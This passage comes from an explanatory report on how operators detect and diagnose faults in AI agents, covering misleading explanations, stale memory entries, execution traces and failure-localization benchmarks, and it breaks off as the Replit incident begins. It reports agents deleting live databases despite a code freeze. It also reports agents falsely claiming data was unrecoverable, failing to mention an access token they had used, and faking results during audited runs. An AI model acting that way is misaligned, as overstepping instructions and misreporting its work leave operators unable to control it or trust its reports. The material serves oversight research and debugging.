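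The experiment with the red warning suggests that inattention, rather than overload, may explain what happened with the bathrooms, because the warning gave people more to read and the harm still went away. Shortening an agent's status panel might therefore not be enough to reveal an anomaly that the operator isn't looking for.

Studies of citations most clearly separate the appearance of competence from competence itself. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and sometimes chose the citations at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. A random citation does not support the answer and takes little time to read, so its effect must come from its appearance. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports the same effect for incorrect and invented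 links in a large experiment with a representative US sample. Both studies measured trust, not whether people acted on wrong answers.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one moral judgment about a picture, with the model's chain of thought, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers varied how certain the text sounded, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely", without changing the argument. Confident wording cut the odds of someone reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, while people's stated trust stayed the same. But the analysis also included flawless reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

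Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also preferred the more polished account. They rated the argument in favor as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the chain of thought, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that describing the AI's reasoning usually does not. For example, the invoice agent's operator would have to redo the whole reconciliation to verify that 300 customers paid twice. But if the display links each refund to the two payments that supposedly justify it, the operator can open one link and see that the customer paid only once.

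*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort, and otherwise accept it. Consistent with this, on hard tasks people over-relied on the AI less when they saw highlighted explanations than when they saw only its prediction. A larger bonus for correct work also reduced over-reliance.

The theory also fits which errors people caught in Park and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had planted three kinds:

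| Error in the reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | What a reader must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | |
| Contradiction | 69% | Compare two statements in the text |
| Invented detail | 66% | Compare the text with the picture and the scenario |
| Omitted step or fact | 39% | Work out what should have been there |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, not a measurement by Park and colleagues. Finding an omission takes nearly as much work as redoing the task, and the explanation doesn't help. Omissions were also the most common error in the real chains of thought that Park and colleagues examined. If an agent's status report leaves out the 1,800 queued refunds, a careful reader could approve every sentence and still miss the omission.

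Kim and colleagues' results show how much a simple check for contradictions can achieve. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

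When answers came without an explanation, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, people who opened one answered correctly only 37% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 24% for people who opened none. That difference may arise because more careful people open more links.

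Showing people arguments for and against an answer might help when they have no source to consult. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong answers with this format, and they accepted more correct answers than they did with no explanation. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, highlighting evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first, and found no significant gain in accuracy. The idea is promising but unproven for incident displays.

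People who are made to think harder about an AI's answer still need something to check. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), techniques that interrupt people before they accept an answer have reduced over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. The check must also be able to reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not expose them. The invoice agent's operator would make the same mistake by confirming that the payment service had reported no errors, because the service can refund the wrong customer without reporting one.

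## Agent memory: finding a wrong or outdated entry

An agent can make a mistake in June because of something it saved in March. In another invented case, an agent looks after a company's servers. In March an engineer tells it that the server build-07 exists only for a load test and that the agent can delete it whenever it needs the space. The agent saves the note "build-07 is disposable", which is true at the time. In April the finance team moves a nightly invoice export onto the same server. In June someone asks the agent to cut cloud costs. It retrieves the note and deletes build-07, and the export stops. The June session looks normal until the deletion, and the operator on call may not know about the load test.

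### How an entry reaches the agent months later

Memory software writes, retrieves, updates and deletes entries, and each operation can go wrong. Du (2026) warns in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that one bad write can affect many later steps.

Some agents decide for themselves what to write to memory, while for others separate software decides. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes one example of such software, Claude-Mem, an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code. After each tool call, Claude-Mem sends the tool's name, arguments and result to a background process, where a language model condenses them into short observations. When the next session starts, Claude-Mem loads recent observations about the same project. An entry can therefore come from a second model that the operator doesn't know about.

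Other systems retrieve entries whose meaning resembles the current task, and may ignore their age. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on a fact given in one session and revised in a later one. On IT operations tasks, agents that searched by similarity succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 75% for agents whose memory overwrote the old value. The search returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. These figures come from a small, older model, and success with similarity search ranged from 30% to 95% across models.

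Overwriting would not have saved build-07, because nobody told the agent about the change in April.

Deletion can also cause strange behavior. Many systems condense old entries to save space, and Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first round of condensing but tends to be gone by the third. An operator who then reads the memory store will find nothing wrong, because the problem is a missing entry.

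In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for outdated information in 100 real coding sessions. A language model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on an old fact despite contrary evidence, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages. This suggests the problem occurs in ordinary work, but a model's annotations are a weak basis for estimating how often.

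### What an operator needs to know about an entry

Six facts would let the operator of the server agent trace the deletion back to March:

| Fact | In the server case | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "build-07 is disposable" | The memory store |
| Author | The agent | A record of writes |
| Time | March 11, with no edits since | A record of writes |
| Source | An engineer's message: "build-07 is just for the load test, delete it whenever" | The March session |
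| Last retrieval | June 18, two minutes before the deletion | A record of reads |
| Actions influenced | Probably the deletion | A comparison of runs with and without the entry |

The source matters most here because it contains a condition missing from the note. An operator who reads "just for the load test" will ask whether the test is over.

Some products already keep the first few facts. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents in which every change creates a permanent version. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an audit log also shows which agent and session a memory came from. The website i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and recent versions for longer. The March version might therefore still exist in June if nobody edited the note, but earlier versions of a frequently edited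 note might not. The company would also have to keep the March session itself so that operators could check the source.

### A retrieved entry may not be the cause

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The record of reads shows that the agent retrieved the note before it deleted the server, but not that it deleted the server because of the note. The agent might have made the same decision after noticing that the server's name began with "build" or that its processor was idle all day.

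Agents often fail to use what they retrieve. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of similarity search on revised facts, the correct value was among the retrieved entries 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. The actual number of uses may be slightly higher, because the automatic check missed some that a human reader recognized.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) found a similar gap in 8,000 runs of agents fixing software bugs. Most of the entries that reached the agents were irrelevant, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system. A language model that had the correct solution judged both relevance and use. It compared each entry with what the agent could already see before counting it as used, because the agent might have taken the same action without the entry.

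Xu and colleagues found harmful use in only 16 runs, and the agent still fixed the bug in 5 of them. Entries are probably less likely to go out of date during bug fixing than over months of maintaining servers. Still, an operator who finds a suspicious entry should treat it as a lead and keep looking for other causes until something confirms it.

Condensed entries are the easiest for an operator to read, but they may be especially unreliable guides to an agent's behavior. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes experiments that altered agents' stored experience. The agents reliably depended on full records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed summaries.

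### Four ways to make memory inspectable

The costs in this table are rough estimates for the server case:

| Method | What it would show | Cost to keep | Cost to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text files | The note's current wording | Almost nothing | Seconds to search for "build-07"; about 40 minutes to read 1,000 lines |
| Log of every memory operation | The write in March and the retrieval in June | Grows with every retrieval, even if no entry changes | Low for one entry, high for a whole session |
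| Memory diff | The note's arrival, if the comparison starts before March 11 | Low, since only changes take up space | Seconds for one session, much longer for three months |
| Replay with the note changed | Whether the agent would have deleted the server anyway | High, since it needs a restorable copy of the agent and its surroundings | Several runs for each suspected entry |

Text files are the simplest option, but people don't read them. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. One opened Codex's memory list and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had asked their agent to repeat what it remembered, but the agent's own account is not an independent check of its memory.

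Zhang and colleagues then had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent. One group shared a text file of memories with the agent, a second had automatic memory with a summary to read, and the third used MemoSync. MemoSync asks the user to approve new entries, shows which entries the agent will use, marks where the agent cites them and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them. The file group scored 76% on knowing what the agent had stored, compared with 87% for automatic memory and 94% for MemoSync. The file group looked at the memory about nine times over four sessions and the MemoSync group about 70 times, although the groups rated their workload about the same.

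However, the measure has a flaw. Zhang and colleagues showed people entries from the store and asked how completely the agent remembered each one. Every entry was stored in full, so someone who always gave the highest rating would have scored 100%. The MemoSync users may have known the store better, or they may have been readier to give high ratings after approving its entries.

A more convincing result is that MemoSync users misjudged how far the agent had applied each entry by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.38 for the file group and 0.42 for automatic memory. But they had built the store themselves over about two hours, whereas an operator in an incident usually inherits one.

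**A log of every operation** records each write, read, update and deletion, with the time and the entries involved. It is the only one of the four methods that directly shows the last retrieval. It should also store the exact text that reached the model, because a length limit can cut an entry short. For example, the agent might have received "build-07 is disposable" without "until the load test ends". The log is tedious to read because some software inserts the same entries before every model call. Xu and colleagues grouped identical repeats while an earlier copy was still visible to the agent, and an operator's view could do the same.

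**A memory diff** lists what changed in the store between two points in time. Letta, which makes memory software for agents, saves every edit in git, the version-control system programmers use to compare versions of code. Producing a diff therefore takes almost no work. A diff also shows deletions, which a text file cannot, so it would reveal the lost instruction about the production database.

**Replay** comes closest to showing whether an entry caused an action. Someone restores the agent to the moment before the deletion, runs it once with the note and once without, and compares what it tries to do. The replayed agent must not be able to reach the real servers. Because language models behave somewhat randomly, one pair of runs proves little. *DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a method for detecting memory that has misled an agent, uses three pairs for each suspected entry. At that rate,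 20 entries would take up to 120 runs.

Replay can mislead in at least two ways. If two entries contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing (*MemCredit*, 2026), so an operator would have to remove every note about build-07 together. The restored copy may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical snapshots from 24 points in test runs where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate.

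The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved it, every copy matched the original. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such an omission would lead to a wrong diagnosis. It does show that someone should first check that an unaltered replay reproduces the original run, because comparing restored copies with one another is not enough.

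### Do memory diffs work better than logs?

Du reports in a survey that some teams have found a simple memory diff more useful for diagnosis than traditional log analysis. Du names no team and cites no test, and there seems to be no controlled comparison. In the closest experiment, MemoSync users reviewed proposed memory changes before each turn, which is much like reading a diff. But they also got citations and checks, and Zhang and colleagues did not test these features separately.

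The claim is plausible for some faults. A diff can be produced from a complete log of writes, so any advantage it has over the log must come from being shorter. If an agent starts misbehaving one morning because of an entry it wrote the night before, a diff of the past day may show that entry in five lines.

In the server case, the same diff would show nothing useful, because the server had changed but the note had not been edited since March. Outdated entries have typically been left unedited, so a recent diff is a poor way to find them. The read log would be better, since it would show the agent retrieving a three-month-old note two minutes before the deletion.

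Some evidence supports detailed records, though it does not involve people. *D²ACCI* (2026) describes a method that records each stage of a memory system's work. For three improvements it tested, those records kept enough evidence to locate failures in 98% to 100% of cases, by the paper's own measure. A fair test of Du's claim would give operators the same incidents with either a diff or a log, include both new and outdated entries, and measure how long operators take to find the cause.

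### StateWise: checking entries before the agent acts

StateWise (October 2026) tries to find a bad entry before it does any damage. When an agent proposes an action that would change something outside the agent, StateWise removes or changes one relevant entry at a time and has the agent plan again without carrying anything out. If the proposed action changes, it depended on that entry, so StateWise checks whether the entry is still true, either by running a read-only command or by asking the developer. If the entry is wrong, StateWise corrects it and keeps the old one on record. The agent then makes a new plan, which has to pass a separate safety check.

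For build-07, removing the note would presumably change the agent's plan to delete the server. A command listing the jobs that run on the server would then show the invoice export.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which the agent should have refused:

| Memory and safeguard | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entry, no safeguard | 80.7% | 0% |
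| Wrong entry, no safeguard | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Entry removed, no safeguard | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong entry, approval required for actions | 36.0% | 0% |
| Wrong entry, StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting a suspicious entry is a reasonable emergency measure, but it leaves the agent without information it needs. StateWise did better than an agent with correct memory and no safeguard, so some of its advantage must come from the extra checking and planning, not only from repairing the entry.

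Peng and colleagues also compared StateWise with other safeguards on a second set of 150 tasks, where it scored 88.7%. CRITIC, a method in which the agent corrects itself using feedback from tools, scored 48.0%. Telling the agent to check current conditions scored 42.0%, partly because the agent checked them in only 105 of the 150 tasks. An instruction such as "verify before deleting" is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

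StateWise's corrections also lasted across tasks, whereas blocking one bad action leaves the wrong entry in memory. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace after each task but keeping the memory. Agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely after StateWise had corrected the entry, compared with 1.0% when the wrong entry remained.

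No people took part in these tests. Peng and colleagues simulated the developer's answers, which is probably why requiring approval prevented every unsafe action. Real people are less reliable; the students in the vehicle experiments accepted about a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Each test case also had a single planted fault, and someone had to specify in advance which kinds of entry each command could check. A real store may contain several wrong entries of kinds nobody anticipated.

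### Entries linked to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that stores short lessons from an agent's past tasks. Each lesson links to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The agent is prompted to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

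Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on household tasks, science experiments and crafting in simulated text worlds, and on tasks with software tools. Agents averaged 90.2 points out of 100 with it, 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 79.5 without memory. Three existing memory systems scored between 80.3 and 81.7. The links also reduced how often agents failed tasks they could normally do without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%, but made each task about 17% more expensive. The version without links also lacked the instruction to consult past runs, so part of the gain may come from that instruction.

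Here too, the researchers tested only agents, and people may use such links less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants never opened a source. But operators in an incident have a specific reason to look, and a link from the note to the engineer's message would save them from searching through three months of sessions.

Evidence links are better at exposing entries that were wrong from the start than entries that have gone out of date. WikiTrace's memory stays fixed after construction, and its tests did not involve facts that later changed. If the engineer had written only "you can delete build-07", the link would have confirmed the note, and the operator would still have needed to check the server.

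## Execution traces: finding the step where an agent went wrong

Besides acting on a bad memory entry, an agent may misread a tool's result, follow an ambiguous instruction or never receive part of a file. Operators can look for these problems in the trace of the run, but the step that looks wrong often comes well after the step that caused the problem.

Here is an invented trace of the invoice agent, reduced to eight steps:

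| Step | Started by | Time | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 01:44:02 | Run begins: "Reconcile the March invoices and correct billing errors" |
| 2 | 1 | 01:44:03 | Memory search returns "duplicate invoices mean double charges" |
| 3 | 1 | 01:44:06 | Billing export returns 4,200 rows |
| 4 | 1 | 01:45:10 | Model call: "2,100 invoices were charged twice. I will refund the duplicates." |
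| 5 | 4 | 01:45:31 | Policy lookup returns "refunds up to $500 need no approval" |
| 6 | 4 | 01:49:50 | Tool call submits 2,100 refunds; the payment service replies "accepted" |
| 7 | 6 | 01:50:00 | Payment service starts issuing refunds, thirty a minute |
| 8 | 1 | 01:50:05 | Model call updates the status line: "correcting approved duplicates" |

Step 7 triggers an alert that pages the operator at 2:00. The mistake is in step 4, where the model took a faulty export as proof that customers had paid twice. Steps 5 and 6 are reasonable given that conclusion, and step 8, the latest, looks normal.

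### Spans, parent links and timestamps

Engineers call each row of such a trace a span, the record of one operation with its start and end times. The second column, the parent link, identifies the operation that started the one in that row. The links lead from the refunds in step 7 back through step 6 to the model's decision in step 4. Step 7 has a start time but no end time, so the payment service is still sending refunds.

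Parent links show which operation started another, but not which information influenced it. No link connects the memory note in step 2 to the decision in step 4, so the operator has to open step 4 and read the text the model received to find that connection.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records and compares what different logging methods capture. Besides timings and costs, a method may record the agents' states, the inputs and results of each operation, any reasoning the agents give, and the permissions that applied. An operator deciding whether to stop an agent needs the permissions as much as the reasoning. The review also found that detailed logs may not contain enough evidence for a diagnosis. The next few lines of the invoice case show how that can happen.

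### Recording what the model received

Suppose the billing export in step 3 ended with the line "4,200 rows for 2,100 invoices: check for repeats", but the file was too long for the context window, so the agent's software cut off the end before passing the file to the model. If the trace stores the complete file, an operator will find the warning and wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. Telling the agent to pay more attention to warnings would not help, because the model never received this one. Changing how the software shortens files might prevent the next incident.

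The record therefore has to contain the model's input as the software sent it, after any truncation and summarizing. *Agent Incident Forensics*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends this and says that most teams store only what each turn added to the conversation. That saves space, but nobody can reconstruct the model's exact input at a given step from it. The post is one engineer's advice and offers no measurements, though its reasoning is sound.

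It also advises against keeping only a sample of runs, since a customer may complain about one that was discarded. Instead, a company can keep the last one to three days of traces in fast storage and move older ones to cheaper storage. It recommends indexing traces by customer and transaction, because an investigation often starts with a disputed refund, before anyone knows which run produced it.

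Products from different companies can read each other's traces only if they use the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for language models and agents, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that companies have begun to adopt them. Tracing tools built on OpenTelemetry record workflows, agents, model calls and tool calls as spans joined by parent links. The conventions give the fields in those spans standard names, of which tianpan.co lists four:

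| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The company or service that ran the model |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the agent's software asked for |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The length of the input, in tokens (words or pieces of words) |

None of these four fields holds the input itself, but an operator could still spot the truncation in the invoice case from the token count. If the export alone came to 84,000 tokens and the model call in step 4 received 60,000, the software must have dropped part of the export.

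Wang and colleagues caution that records in a shared format do not always mean the same thing, so an operator who moves between two products may need to check what counts as a step in each.

### Checkpoints and replay

A replay starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment. In the invoice case, an engineer could restore the agent to just before step 4, put back the missing line of the export and see whether the model still decides that customers paid twice.

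As with replays that test a memory entry, the copy must not be able to reach the real payment service, and an unaltered run should first reproduce the original behavior. The replay should also use the recorded tool results, because somebody may have repaired the billing export by then. The model version, its randomness settings and the descriptions of its tools must match the original run. If any of them differs, the engineer may attribute a change in behavior to the restored line when the mismatch caused it.

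All this takes time, so replay is mostly useful once somebody has stopped the agent or confined it.

### AGDebugger: editing a run and trying again

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built multi-agent systems. The developers complained that they had to read long conversations after the fact, could not interrupt a run that was going wrong, and had to restart from the beginning to test each fix.

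Epperson and colleagues then built AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before it processes each message. A developer can pause a run, send a new message, or go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. AGDebugger keeps the old run, shows the new one beside it in an overview, and marks where the two diverge.

Fourteen people from one technology company, all of whom had worked with language models, tested it. They examined two failed runs, one with 71 messages and the other with 90, in which a team of five agents had tried to use the web to answer questions such as how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season.

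In the first part of the study, six participants had 15 minutes to look for errors in each of the two runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without editing or the overview for the other. They read for about ten minutes on average before editing anything. Five of the six preferred the full version, but participants described the errors equally well with both. Being able to rerun the agents apparently did not help them find out what had gone wrong, although six people are too few to rule out a benefit.

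In the second part, eight other participants received a list of the errors the first group had found and spent 30 minutes trying to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen gave an agent more specific instructions, and the rest either simplified the instructions or changed the plan. Two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the correct answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run.

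Participants still often could not tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents' behavior varies from run to run and a change may have no visible effect until several messages later. They also needed to know how each agent worked. For example, some told the web-browsing agent to visit several sites at once, but it could handle only one action per instruction. AGDebugger also cannot undo what an agent has done in the outside world, such as sending an email.

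Unlike an operator in an incident, the participants had the advantage of reading about a finished run, knowing the correct answer, and facing no harm while they read. The runs were fairly short, but their logs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. Each would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, which was longer than the time allowed. Epperson and colleagues suggested automatic error detection as a next step.

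### Naming the agent and naming the step

Two months later, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that started much of the research on this problem. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts identified the agent responsible for the failure and its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Labeling the runs took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run.

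A language model was then used to find the same agent and step. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, which it named correctly in 53.5% of runs, while giving it one step at a time worked best for finding the step, which it named correctly in 14.2%. On the shorter logs, which had at most ten steps, a model given the whole log found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with the 19% expected from random guessing.

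The model in the main tests was GPT-4o, so these figures are history. Later benchmarks used newer models and better methods:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical length of a run | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | Questions from the web and files | 22 steps | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentRx (2026) | Retail customer service | 36 steps | 66.7% | 42.7% |
| | Cloud-service incidents | 3 steps | 82.5% | 82.5% |
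| | Web and file tasks | 33 steps | 71.2% | 36.4% |
| LongRCA Bench (2026) | Coding, travel planning, web and service tasks | 145 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Traverse (2026) | Software engineering | 28 steps | Not tested | 26.8% |
| | Computer use | 33 steps | Not tested | 32.3% |
| | Biology data analysis | 10 steps | Not tested | 63.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the benchmarks use different models and count steps differently. Still, the results suggest that the exact step is easiest to find in short runs, which people can read for themselves.

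*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) improved on the Who&When approach by checking each step against rules before asking a model for a verdict. The software derives these rules from the agent's tool descriptions, any company policy and earlier steps. For instance, if an agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, the software counts the options in the tool's response. On retail tasks, the method found the right step in 42.7% of runs, compared with 18.8% for a version of Who&When. A similar rule for the invoice agent might compare the number of refunds with the number of duplicate payments.

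*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) contains 1,140 longer failed runs. In the median run, the agents took another 48 steps after the decisive error. The best method looks up the original text of suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already present in an instruction from another agent. It named the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the agent most often at fault in that kind of task would have been right in 40.3%. With stronger models, on a subset of 200 runs, the method found the exact step up to 31.5% of the time.

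During an incident, an operator looking after ten agents may only need to know which one to stop, and could look for the faulty step afterwards. However, the agent responsible for the error may not be the one doing damage. If a planning agent orders the wrong refunds and a payment agent sends them, these benchmarks would label the planner as the responsible agent. An operator who stopped only the planner would leave the payment agent sending refunds.

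### Why the exact step is hard to find

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Traverse, examined 2,518 agent runs to see how failures develop. In software engineering, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. So once an agent has gone wrong, a reader can find many real errors that are not where the problem began. Invalid commands and repeated actions were the most common kind of mistake, and about two-thirds of them resulted from an earlier mistake.

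The last step of a run rarely shows where the agent went wrong. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, that step looked correct on its own, like the status update in step 8 of the invoice trace. Rahman and colleagues also audited runs that had passed their final check and found that some agents had deleted data or faked a result along the way.

Models were better at noticing that a run had failed than at finding where it failed, but they tended to make different kinds of errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, yet about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. An operator would need to know which kind of error a monitoring model tends to make before deciding how much to trust it when it flags nothing.

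Specialized training may help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labeled runs, and report that it found the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than the ones in these tests.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is hard partly because people disagree about which step it was. When two annotators independently labeled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and more than a third of the pairs chose steps over 20 apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements. Agreement was much higher in Rahman and colleagues' study, where the runs were shorter, but in about 43% of the failed runs there, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive step.

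The benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. Rahman and colleagues count the first wrong decision, judged on what the agent knew at the time, even if the agent later recovers. Barke and colleagues count the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In the invoice trace, one annotator might blame step 4, because the model could have checked the payments before concluding anything. Another might say that decision was reasonable given the truncated file, and that the agent's mistake was submitting all 2,100 refunds at once in step 6. Both answers would help an operator, but a benchmark would count only one as correct.

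Looking for the section of a trace that contains an error may therefore be more practical than looking for the exact step. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 runs by research agents, each divided into about 12 passages, in which the task is to identify the passages that contain errors. An operator could read one passage in a minute or two. Scores in the step benchmarks also rose when answers close to the correct step were counted. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake 49% of the time, compared with 22% for the exact step.

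### Is the limit reasoning or access?

All these benchmarks give the model a complete record and test how well it reads that record. In a live system, the investigator may not be able to reach the decisive evidence. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how a coding agent, Claude Code, diagnosed eight database incidents over ten days at a large technology company. Here the agent was the investigator, not the system that had failed.

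Three of the incidents were fairly simple, and the agent had all the information it needed. The other five depended on many processes using the database at the same time, and in each the agent settled on a wrong cause before it found the right one. Pinto compared the agent's transcripts with the record of code changes and checked, for each wrong guess, whether the evidence against it had been available to the agent. The agent lacked access to evidence in all five incidents, and in four it also made a reasoning error.

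One incident involved a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for something the other has locked. The database had written a full report showing which process was waiting for which, but the agent could read only the application's log, which kept just the beginning of the error message. Unable to see what caused the deadlock, the agent wrote code to retry the operation and misunderstood how the retry would affect unsaved work. In another incident, the agent ruled out six possible causes of slow message sending before it checked a setting in a file it could read all along, though it lacked the live measurements that would have shown the setting was the bottleneck.

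Pinto concludes that access was the most common limit, but the evidence is thin. Pinto was the engineer directing the agent, classified the incidents alone, and did not compare the results with runs where the agent had better access or a stronger model. A less capable open-weight model handled about 79% of the agent's calls, so a stronger one might have avoided some of the reasoning errors.

Still, the deadlock report is a convincing example. A human responder with the same log would also have failed to diagnose the deadlock, because expertise helps only with evidence that someone can see. In Pinto's account, the engineer caught the agent's wrong guesses by knowing what evidence to ask for, such as a live view of the locks, and by checking whether each fix had held.

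For human responders, this suggests testing access before an incident. Whoever will be on call for the invoice agent should confirm that they can open the payment queue, read complete error messages and see the model's inputs without waiting for a colleague to grant permission. In one of Pinto's incidents, the agent began its search in a test environment instead of the live one, so a display should also label the environment it shows.

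Some evidence disappears before anyone can inspect it. A database lock, for example, may last less than a second, so Pinto proposes a "flight recorder" that continuously saves lock waits and full deadlock reports. The team also kept a file of causes it had already ruled out. Doing so takes almost no effort, and the file would be equally useful to someone taking over an incident at a shift change.

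### Time to diagnosis and wrong pointers

None of the localization benchmark studies showed the results to operators, so we don't know whether automatically pointing to a step makes diagnosis faster. The benchmarks also use finished runs, and all except Traverse include only runs already known to have gone wrong. During an incident, the run may still be going, and the operator may not know whether anything is wrong.

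Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, which allows a rough estimate of the time a suggested step could save. Suppose reading a trace takes 24 minutes, checking a suggested step takes three, and the suggestion is right 30% of the time. An operator who checks the suggestion first and reads the trace only if the suggestion is wrong would need 3 + 0.7 × 24, or about 20 minutes on average. That saves about four minutes, provided the operator always recognizes a wrong suggestion.

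People often accept wrong recommendations. Students in the vehicle experiments accepted about a quarter of the program's wrong ones. If operators accepted wrong pointers at the same rate, about one incident in six would end with the wrong diagnosis, and operators could end up changing a healthy component while the real fault continued. This is only a rough guess, because the students' program was right far more often than the pointers are, and the students might have trusted a less accurate program less.

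A wrong pointer can also be hard to recognize, because the step it points to may contain a real error. In one of the runs that Barke and colleagues examined, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the missing file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent, which then gave an unsupported answer. AgentRx's model blamed the safety filter instead of the earlier false belief. A person who opened step 51 would have found a real block and might well have stopped looking.

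A display could reduce this risk by showing several candidate steps in chronological order, each with the input the model received. The operator of the invoice agent might then see steps 4, 6 and 7 together and start with the earliest. The operator can open step 4 in seconds, but needs the payment service's records, which show one payment per invoice, to confirm that the agent went wrong there.

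## Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS: relying on the agent's own account

Asking an agent what happened is much quicker than reading its trace. Two people asked after coding agents deleted their companies' live databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both agents admitted the deletion and listed the instructions they had broken. But the first also wrongly claimed that the data was unrecoverable, and the second did not mention the access token it had found and used.

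### Replit, July 2025

Replit hosts apps and provides an AI agent that builds them from plain-English requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had told it to stop making changes, an instruction he called a "code and action freeze".

His company's account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counts eleven warnings in capital letters and explains that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, which the agent could disregard. The agent could also reach the live data directly, because Replit used one database for testing and real use.

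On July 18, the ninth day of the project, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database. The agent's account grew as he questioned it:

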